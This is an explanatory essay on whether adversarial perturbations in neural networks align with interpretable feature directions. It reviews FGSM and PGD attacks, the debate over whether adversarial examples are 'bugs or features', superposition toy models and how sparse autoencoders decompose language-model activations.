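# Do adversarial perturbations in language models point along interpretable feature directions? What sparse autoencoders can show

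## What are adversarial perturbations, feature directions and sparse autoencoders?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a neural network's input, or to the numbers it computes internally, chosen to make the output wrong. The change is usually very small. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and an image classifier then labelled every one of them an ostrich. Researchers still disagree about why this happens, including whether a perturbation pushes the network along directions that stand for something a person could name, such as fur or the French language, or only combines accidental effects. Researchers often look inside language models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits the first network's internal numbers into a sum of a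 few mostly interpretable parts.

### Perturbations with a size limit

An image classifier f takes a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a label. A perturbation δ is adversarial if f(x + δ) differs from f(x) while the size of δ stays within a limit ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The double bars denote a norm, which is a measure of size. Under the L∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single number, so every pixel value may change by up to ε. Under the L2 norm, it is the ordinary length of δ as a vector. The limit approximates the requirement that a person would still give the image its original label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and distinguishes untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which must produce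 one particular label.

A small adversarial perturbation can do more harm than much larger random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

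The quickest way to find a harmful direction comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training already requires the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of each of the network's parameters on its error. The same calculation gives the effect of each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient and moves every pixel by the full allowance in that direction:

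δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker moves by a small amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and pulls the result back inside the limit whenever it has strayed outside:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

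Here Π is the step that pulls the result back within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around a single image. The final losses were very close together, but the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. So one image has a great many successful perturbations that share almost no direction in pixel space, and it makes little sense to ask what "the" adversarial direction of an image means. The same paper uses PGD for adversarial training. At each training step, the trainer looks for the worst perturbation within the limit and then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image correctly.

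### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a classifier that only multiplies and adds. Suppose it computes a score w·x from a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose we then change every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every contribution is positive and the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.015. Both changes are equally faint to the eye, but the first has nearly 400 times the effect on the score. Goodfellow and colleagues showed more generally that, for a fixed limit on the change to each input, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

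They also tried it on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The best perturbation for such a model is the sign of every weight, so it can be read directly from the model, but a person looking at it would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s. A perturbation can therefore follow exactly the evidence a model uses and still look like noise.

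Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to many inputs to add up in the same way. The success of FGSM supports this argument, though *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against its strict version. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they act as different linear functions in different regions of input space. If the strict version were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. Accumulation over many inputs is a real mechanism, but it does not fully describe what happens inside a deep network.

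### Activations and feature directions

A network's activation at a layer is the vector of numbers it computes there for a given input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector from a table, called its embedding. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps as a running sum, in which each layer takes in the current vector at a token's position, computes an update, and adds it to that vector. This sum is called the residual stream, and a final matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token. Anyone with access to the model's internals can move the residual stream by any amount in any direction, whereas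 an attacker who can only type has to swap whole tokens.

The same authors point out that the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So there is little reason to expect a single entry, such as the 17th, to mean anything, and if the vectors have interpretable parts, those parts are directions.

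That is the usual working assumption, which Stevinson and colleagues write as

h ≈ Σ aᵢvᵢ

where h is the activation, each vᵢ is a feature direction, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input. A French recipe would have a large a for "is in French", another for cooking, and values at or near zero for almost everything else. Only this last step is linear. How strongly the network registers French may be a very complicated function of the text.

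"Feature" has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) preferred not to define it as a property that people can understand, because a network may well represent something useful that nobody has named yet. Their working definition is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. Under that definition, a perturbation could point along a feature direction that isn't interpretable.

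### Superposition and interference

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model presumably has to represent far more properties than that, and according to the superposition hypothesis it does so with directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The space can hold many more of these. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives a formula for the angle between the closest pair in a random collection of directions. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of only about 0.1.

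The price is interference. To read off feature j, take the dot product of the activation with its direction. If every direction has length 1, the result is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

with the sum running over every other feature i. The term aⱼ is the true signal, and the rest is false signal from whatever else is active. The opening example in Elhage and colleagues' toy-model paper packs five features into two dimensions, where they settle into a pentagon if each feature is rarely active. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. A network can cope with this as long as few features are active at once, because it can subtract a small constant and cut off whatever falls below zero.

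In a large space each overlap is tiny, but the overlaps can add up as the pixels did. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1, each with a cosine of either 0.016 or −0.016 to feature j. If the signs are random, the total interference is about 0.16, which is easy to filter out. If the signs all align, it is 1.6, more than feature j would register if it were present at strength 1. Ordinary inputs rarely line up like this, but an attacker can search for one that does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that this may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

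### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, it should be possible to recover those directions from a large enough sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to do this. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, trained without any information about which features exist.

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one number for each entry in a dictionary much larger than the activation itself. A sparsity rule sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the survivors:

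ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The fᵢ are the surviving numbers, the dᵢ are the dictionary directions (the columns of the decoder's matrix), and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction error h − ĥ small while keeping few entries active. The number of entries active on one input is called the L0. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions and an average L0 of 80 or 160.

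SAEs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set negative values to zero and minimised

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty grows with the size of each active value as well as with their number, so it pushes every active value towards zero and the SAE underestimates how strongly a feature is present. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values and discards the others, fixing L0 in advance. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations.

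A fixed k is awkward when some tokens involve more features than others. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead gave each direction its own learned threshold. Their JumpReLU rule sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 0.8 stays at 0.8. The training penalty is then L0. Because L0 is a count, it changes in jumps and has no slope for training to follow, so they estimated a slope from the values in a narrow window around each threshold. At equal sparsity on Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK. He and colleagues also use JumpReLU.

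No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and the error can make the model's predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Dictionary directions come without labels, and another language model now writes most of the labels. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues followed, the labelling model gets passages on which a direction is active and writes a short description. It then uses only that description to predict how active the direction will be on other text, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Among the first five directions in one of their dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a label about legal terms and court cases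 scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predictions tended to be slightly higher where the real values were lower. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test called fuzzing, in which the model gets sentences with certain tokens marked and judges from the label whether the right tokens are marked. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, skip the example passages and train a language model to describe a direction that they insert into its own activations.

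Researchers can also test a label by changing the direction it describes and measuring the effect on the model's output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a direction that was active on apostrophes, the next-token score for "s" fell the most. Few labels are tested this way, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) notes that their general reliability is still an open concern.

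### What "points along an interpretable direction" can mean

With these pieces in place, the claim that adversarial perturbations point along interpretable directions turns out to cover three separate claims.

The claim may be about the input, meaning that the perturbation δ is itself a meaningful pattern. In an image, that could be a faint trace of fur, or a texture that occurs with cats in natural photographs but that people never notice. Researchers have long disputed whether image perturbations carry such patterns, a debate usually summed up as "bugs or features". For a language model, the counterpart is a string of added tokens whose content is related to the wrong answer.

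It may instead be a claim that Δh, the activation on the perturbed input minus the activation on the original, lies mostly along one or a few interpretable directions. This can be true even when the input pattern is meaningless. For example, a string of gibberish could in principle shift the residual stream mostly along the direction for "is in French".

Or Δh may be spread thinly over many otherwise unrelated features whose directions all overlap with the one that changes the output. Gorton and Lewis suggest this is why perturbations look like noise. Even if every feature had a good label, the labels would not explain the mistake, because the overlaps cause it.

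We can't tell these apart just by finding that the last activation moved towards the wrong answer, because every successful attack moves it that way. A classifier's score for each class is the dot product of its last activation with a vector for that class, so an attack that turns a "cat" into an "ostrich" has to move the activation some way along the ostrich vector minus the cat vector. We need to measure how much of Δh lies along that direction, and check whether earlier layers already show a shift that a person can name.

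### How much alignment to expect from chance

The natural measurement is the cosine between Δh and each dictionary direction, compared with the cosine typical of random directions. Cai and colleagues proved that the angles between random directions concentrate around 90° as the number of dimensions grows. The typical cosine is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 with a direction picked in advance would therefore be about six times the typical chance value.

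Researchers usually search the dictionary for the best match rather than picking a direction in advance, which makes the cosine expected by chance a good deal higher. Among 65,536 random directions, the one closest to a given random vector will have a cosine of about 0.07. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies along that direction, here about half of one percent. The 80 best-aligned of those directions would together account for a little under a fifth of the squared length of a purely random vector, so a result such as "80 dictionary directions explain 15% of the change" is no better than chance.

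These figures are probably too low for a real model, because its activations do not fill their space evenly. If the vectors effectively occupied only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the typical chance cosine would rise to 0.05 and the highest of 65,536 to about 0.21. It is safer to compare an adversarial perturbation with harmless changes of the same size in the same model, such as a paraphrase or random noise.

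Claims that a direction is interpretable also need a control, such as random directions. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated single neurons in an image network looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated random directions. Cunningham and colleagues ran the comparison in a language model using automated interpretability scores. The SAE's directions scored much higher than random ones in the early layers, but only slightly higher than the alternatives by the final layer.

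## Do the perturbations that fool image classifiers carry meaningful patterns?

Standard attacks usually find perturbations containing patterns that help to classify natural images, although people can rarely recognise these patterns. Researchers can also find perturbations without such patterns if they look for them. The debate took shape when Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a network on photographs that all appeared mislabelled and found that it still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

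### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number. This is broader than a feature direction, since no network has to represent it. They work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

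E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over natural images. A useful feature is also robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose photographs of dogs contained a faint checkerboard that made alternate pixels 1/255 brighter and darker, and photographs of cats contained the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped. The checkerboard would separate dogs from cats very well, and nobody would notice it. An attacker who can change each pixel value by 2/255 could turn one checkerboard into the other. The shape of the ears also separates dogs from cats, but a change of 2/255 hardly affects it.

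Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps predict the label, even a fragile one. Adversarial training discourages the use of fragile features because the worst-case perturbation turns them into evidence against the correct label.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that this definition is too loose. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all natural images and differs only on images slightly outside the data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, and only experiments can show whether real photographs contain anything like the checkerboard.

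### Filtering the training images

Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. They took a training photograph, say of a cat, and recorded the network's activation at the layer just before its output. Then they picked an unrelated photograph at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activation as the cat photograph. They added the result to a new training set with the label "cat". Any feature the robust network does not use should still come from the unrelated photograph, so it should not help a new network predict the label.

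They built a second set the same way from an ordinary network. Those images mostly still looked like the unrelated photograph, so most of their labels seem wrong to a person. They then trained new networks on both sets, without adversarial training, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. The attack sizes below are L2 lengths, and a length of 0.5 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2/255.

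| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a network that withstood many attacks, so ordinary training alone doesn't make networks fragile. But at the larger attack size, the network's accuracy was less than a third of what adversarial training gives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found even less robustness with a stronger set of attacks, and suggested that robust features may not be enough to make a network robust.

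Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer a different explanation for the shortfall. They used a network trained on the robust set to build another set of images. These images looked much more like the non-robust set, but they should have looked like their labels if the network had relied on robust features. The network had apparently gone back to fragile features, which it could still compute from the filtered images. So filtering the images doesn't determine which features a network will learn from them.

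### Labels that match only the perturbation

The second experiment tests the perturbations themselves. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to find a perturbation, of L2 length at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network assign the photograph to a different class. They then labeled the perturbed image with that class. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "deer". To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong. They trained a new network on these images and labels, then tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

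The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly after training on the random version and 43.7% after training on the shifted version. Guessing would give 10%. The same experiment on a version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with its classes grouped into nine, gave 87.9% and 64.4%.

The 43.7% accuracy would be very surprising if perturbations were meaningless noise. Every photograph of a cat in the shifted training set had the label "deer", so a network that learned from the visible content would call the test cats deer and get almost everything wrong. Only a faint perturbation on photographs of birds connected the label "cat" with real cats. Yet across all ten classes, the network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the label suggested by the visible content only 16.2% of the time. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that natural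 photographs of the target class also contain.

The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The new network then predicted the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. This fits their account, since perturbations made with a network that doesn't rely on fragile features wouldn't add those features to the images.

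*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answers several replies to the paper in the online journal Distill. In one reply, Gabriel Goh found that a network trained on the random version could still learn from robust features. Suppose a visible, robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove any connection between this feature and the label, but the perturbations restore a weak one that a network could learn, because every image with the new label "cat" moves slightly towards 1. The shifted version doesn't have this problem. A dog labelled "cat" would still have a value of about −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would get ordinary images wrong. The shifted version's 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random version's 63.3%, although it is lower.

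Goh also looked directly for useful, non-robust features by measuring how useful and how robust different linear features of real images are, and visualized some of them. Engstrom and colleagues, who had only inferred that such features exist, welcomed this as a first look at them.

Another of Goh's examples fit the theory less well. If you add a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one, the sum still predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing only the useless part. The sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature even though the perturbation carries no information about the class. Engstrom and colleagues replied that attacks can't rely only on mixtures like this. If they did, the useful part of each mixture would have been paired with the wrong label in the shifted training set, and the new network would have failed on real photographs.

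Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might only be copying the first one through its mistakes, a process known as distillation. The authors partly agreed. They had trained networks with different architectures on the same images, so the second network could have copied only the first one's features, not its weights. Those features help with real photographs only if they predict real labels.

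### Perturbations that teach nothing

Whether a perturbation contains a useful pattern depends on how the attacker looks for it. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class. If the attacker wants a dog to become a plane, Nakkiran points out, this may include making the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To remove such hints, Nakkiran trained ten other networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights, and then searched for perturbations that lowered

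L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten and L is the loss. The perturbation has to fool f while the other networks keep giving the right answer.

Such perturbations were easy to find. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, they fooled f 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. But when Nakkiran tried them on a newly trained network, they produced the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment, training on these perturbations gave 2.5% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 23.7% for PGD. These perturbations are bugs, because they exploit a peculiarity of one trained network.

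A network can be vulnerable to small perturbations even when the data contain no fragile pattern to exploit. Nakkiran generated 10,000 images that were all black or all white, added some noise to the pixels and gave about a tenth of them the wrong label. A linear rule can tell the two classes apart even after an attack of size 0.9. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after an attack of size 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the training images, and became fragile as its decision boundary bent to fit the wrong labels.

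Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, not that all adversarial examples come from features.

In 2026 Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks produce each kind. They attacked one network with PGD and checked how much each perturbation changed the average output of four others, which differed from the first only in their random starting weights. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means as much change as between natural images from the two classes. If we count scores below 0.10 as bugs, bugs made up 64.3% of successful perturbations at 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest successful attacks mostly exploit peculiarities of one network, while nearly all those at 8/255, a common limit for CIFAR-10, also affect the other networks.

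The two kinds also behave differently when the image changes slightly. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to perturbed images. Images made with ordinary PGD kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct label.

This count assumes that anything affecting all five networks is a pattern in the data. But networks with the same architecture and training photographs could also make the same mistakes, perhaps because superposition gave them similar overlaps between features. Training a new network on the perturbations is a stricter test, because a shared mistake wouldn't help it classify natural photographs. With ordinary perturbations, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% for the random version and 33.4% for the shifted version, but only 11.3% and 7.8%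 with perturbations made by Nakkiran's method. Networks therefore learned almost nothing from the perturbations that don't transfer between networks.

### Do the patterns help with other tasks?

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network predict labels, but doubt that this makes the features real. If someone stamped a small mark on every photograph of a cat, the mark would also predict the label. Li and colleagues propose that a real feature should be useful under several kinds of learning, and they test three that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove noise.

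They used the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, trained networks on each, and fitted a linear classifier to the activations. They then compared its accuracy with that obtained from the original photographs. Under the least favourable kind of learning, the robust version kept 79% of the original accuracy and the non-robust version kept 31%. In the original experiments, the two versions had been nearly equal with ordinary supervised training.

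I think this comparison is somewhat unfair to the non-robust features. A non-robust image looks like the unrelated photograph it was made from. Training without labels encourages a network to represent the visible photograph, but does little to make it keep the faint pattern on top. Some of the loss would therefore occur even if the pattern were common in natural images.

Li and colleagues' experiment with attacks avoids this problem. They made adversarial examples for networks trained with each kind of learning and tested them on the others. The examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when both had the same architecture. This is better evidence that many of the patterns matter mainly for supervised classification. The patterns could still be real properties of photographs, but ones that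 a network needs for little besides telling ten classes apart.

### How a perturbation can contain a class

Later theory gives one explanation of how something that looks like noise can teach a network about real classes. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer and two classes. For the simplest loss function, they proved that the perturbation for an image xₙ lies along

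Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ

apart from a remainder that matters less as training time and the number of pixels grow. The xₖ are the training images, the yₖ are their labels (+1 or −1), and Φ is a positive weight that depends on the two images. If all the weights were equal and the classes had the same size, the sum would point along the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. With unequal weights it is a more complicated blend of the entire training set, and it need not resemble any photograph in it.

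The blend still contains information about the difference between the classes. Kumano and colleagues proved that a second network can learn this difference from the perturbations alone, and that its predictions match the first network's for images far enough from the boundary between the classes. The team's earlier *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) had reached similar conclusions, including for perturbations of only a few pixels, but assumed that all training images are perpendicular to one another. The newer proof works for any data, but it assumes that the network's weights hardly move during training, which often isn't true of the deep networks people use. It therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains the experiments on CIFAR-10.

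### When people can recognise the pattern

Adversarial training changes what the perturbations look like. Ilyas and colleagues cite an observation by Tsipras, Santurkar, Engstrom and others that the gradients of robust networks tend to look more meaningful to people. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Attacks follow the gradient, so perturbations made against a robust network look more like the target class. Ilyas and colleagues saw a related effect when they built their training images from random noise instead of unrelated photographs. Only the images made with the robust network, not the ordinary one, resembled the originals.

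Their theory of two overlapping clouds of data shows why this might happen. Suppose each image is just two numbers. The first averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a variance of 0.001. The second number differs less between the classes but separates them much more reliably, because its averages are more than three standard deviations from zero. The best classifier weights each number by its average for dogs divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second number, while the line from the average cat to the average dog runs almost entirely along the first. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.11.

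Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in this setting acts roughly like adding a constant to every variance. If we add 0.1 to both variances, the weights become about 0.91 and 0.99, and the cosine rises to 0.75. To fool the new classifier, an attacker has to move a dog image some way towards the average cat, which a person is more likely to notice.

People may also recognise something in perturbations made for ordinary networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They matched the computer's label much more often than chance on most of the images. But someone could guess "ostrich" from a trace of texture while still seeing a dog, so the result doesn't show that the perturbations changed which object anyone saw.

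Even the most robust networks assign many images to classes where people would not put them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. To sample this set for "cat", they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the samples from an ordinary network varied in about 3,060 dimensions. By the same measure, natural photographs of one class vary in about 10. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave results as extreme for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

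Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the set of images a network confidently labels "cat" fills nearly all of image space, so every photograph of a dog lies close to it. As expected, across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to be more robust. But even the most robust networks had sets far larger than the human ones, and only the classes with the lowest dimensions produced samples that began to look right to people.

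These numbers describe whole images, though, so they are weaker evidence about perturbations. The samples begin as noise, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident, so much of the spread may come from the starting noise. Each sample could consist of different noise plus the same faint cat pattern. The result shows that the network needs little of what people recognise as a cat, which is compatible with the view of Ilyas and colleagues.

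### Predictive patterns and interpretable ones

Robustness and interpretability often improve together. Adversarial training tends to give clearer pictures of what a network's units respond to, and some methods meant to make networks more interpretable also make them more robust. A natural explanation is that the fragile features and the incomprehensible features are mostly the same. Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. If they are right, interpretability research that depends on people understanding networks intuitively will always miss part of what ordinary networks do.

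The shifted-label experiment supports this argument most strongly, because its result would be hard to explain if all perturbations were bugs. The need for Nakkiran to add a term to the loss to get perturbations that networks learned nothing from also supports it, since standard attacks of moderate size find useful patterns by default. Transfer between networks is weaker support, for the reason given above.

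There are reasonable objections. Adversarial training makes a network respond less sharply to small changes, which could improve both robustness and interpretability without any other connection between the two. Superposition would also explain why networks might have many bugs, even large networks that perform well, so anyone who finds that account plausible may consider the evidence for features less decisive than it looks. And the CIFAR-10 experiments show that useful, non-robust patterns exist and that networks use them, but not what share of a network's behaviour depends on them.

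Another weakness of the pessimistic argument is that people may be able to understand a pattern they can't see. Nobody would notice the checkerboard in the earlier example, but anyone could understand it once a researcher had measured and described it. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether patterns are predictive by training a new network on them and counting its correct answers. To test whether a pattern is interpretable, we would need people to describe it, and then check whether we can use their description to tell which images contain it. A pattern can pass the first test without passing the second. In their reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that a network can learn to classify images from their high-frequency components alone. These are the finest variations from pixel to pixel, and they look meaningless to people. The result shows that this fine detail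 contains information that predicts the label, but not how a cat's fine detail differs from a dog's.

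## Can overlapping features explain why the perturbations look like noise?

In small artificial models, overlapping features can explain why perturbations look like noise. The overlap is enough to make these models vulnerable, and the most effective perturbation changes many inputs unrelated to either the right or the wrong answer. If image networks work the same way, a perturbation could be the sum of hundreds of meaningful patterns and still look like noise. The evidence from trained image classifiers is weaker, partly because adversarial examples can also arise without overlapping features.

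### A model that copies its input

Elhage and colleagues found the link in a toy model that only has to reproduce its input. The input x is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The model squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a negative constant in b also removes small false signals.

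If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the reading of the first feature depends only on that feature, and the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each ±ε is a small overlap with another feature. An attacker can raise the first reading without changing the first feature, by raising the features with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one.

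In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the first row is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), which has a length of 1.58. An attack of length 0.1 along this row shifts the reading before the ReLU by 0.158, compared with 0.1 if the features didn't overlap. When feature directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, the squared length of each row equals the number of features per dimension, here 5/2. Models with more features per dimension should therefore be easier to attack.

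Elhage and colleagues measured crowding by adding the squared lengths of the feature directions and dividing by the number of dimensions. This gives roughly the number of represented features per dimension, because most features the model represents have a length of about 1 and those it ignores have a length near 0. Their attacks could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the model's vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

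They first tried to find the attacks by gradient descent. In very sparse models, though, the ReLU outputs are zero about 99% of the time, so there is often no gradient to follow, and a vulnerable model can look robust. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from W and used the one that did the most damage.

More training data wouldn't necessarily remove the weakness. Even with unlimited sparse data, the toy model's best solution uses superposition, because representing the extra features lowers its loss more than the resulting interference on ordinary inputs raises it.

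Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. They noted that if superposition were the main cause, it could also explain several other facts. Robust models would be less accurate because they represent fewer features, and easier to interpret because those features overlap less. Attacks would transfer between models if the training data determined which features overlap. These predictions favour superposition only weakly, because an account based on non-robust features also predicts the loss of accuracy and the transfer.

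### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested whether changing superposition changes vulnerability, and vice versa, using a toy model with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 models that differed in how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. Rare features seldom interfere with one another, so a model can represent more of them. Superposition began when the share of time each feature was active fell to about 60%, and vulnerability generally rose with superposition. With the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had calculated, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

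This experiment changes the test data along with the amount of superposition, since a model trained on rare features is also tested on them. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect they found look smaller, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs let a signal through, which should make a model look more robust.

They then trained the models to be robust and measured how superposition changed. Half of the training loss came from ordinary inputs and half from inputs perturbed by up to 10% of their length. At the same sparsity, the robust models represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair of models they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. An attack on the ordinary model also activated many interfering features at once, while the robust model's activations stayed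 sparse.

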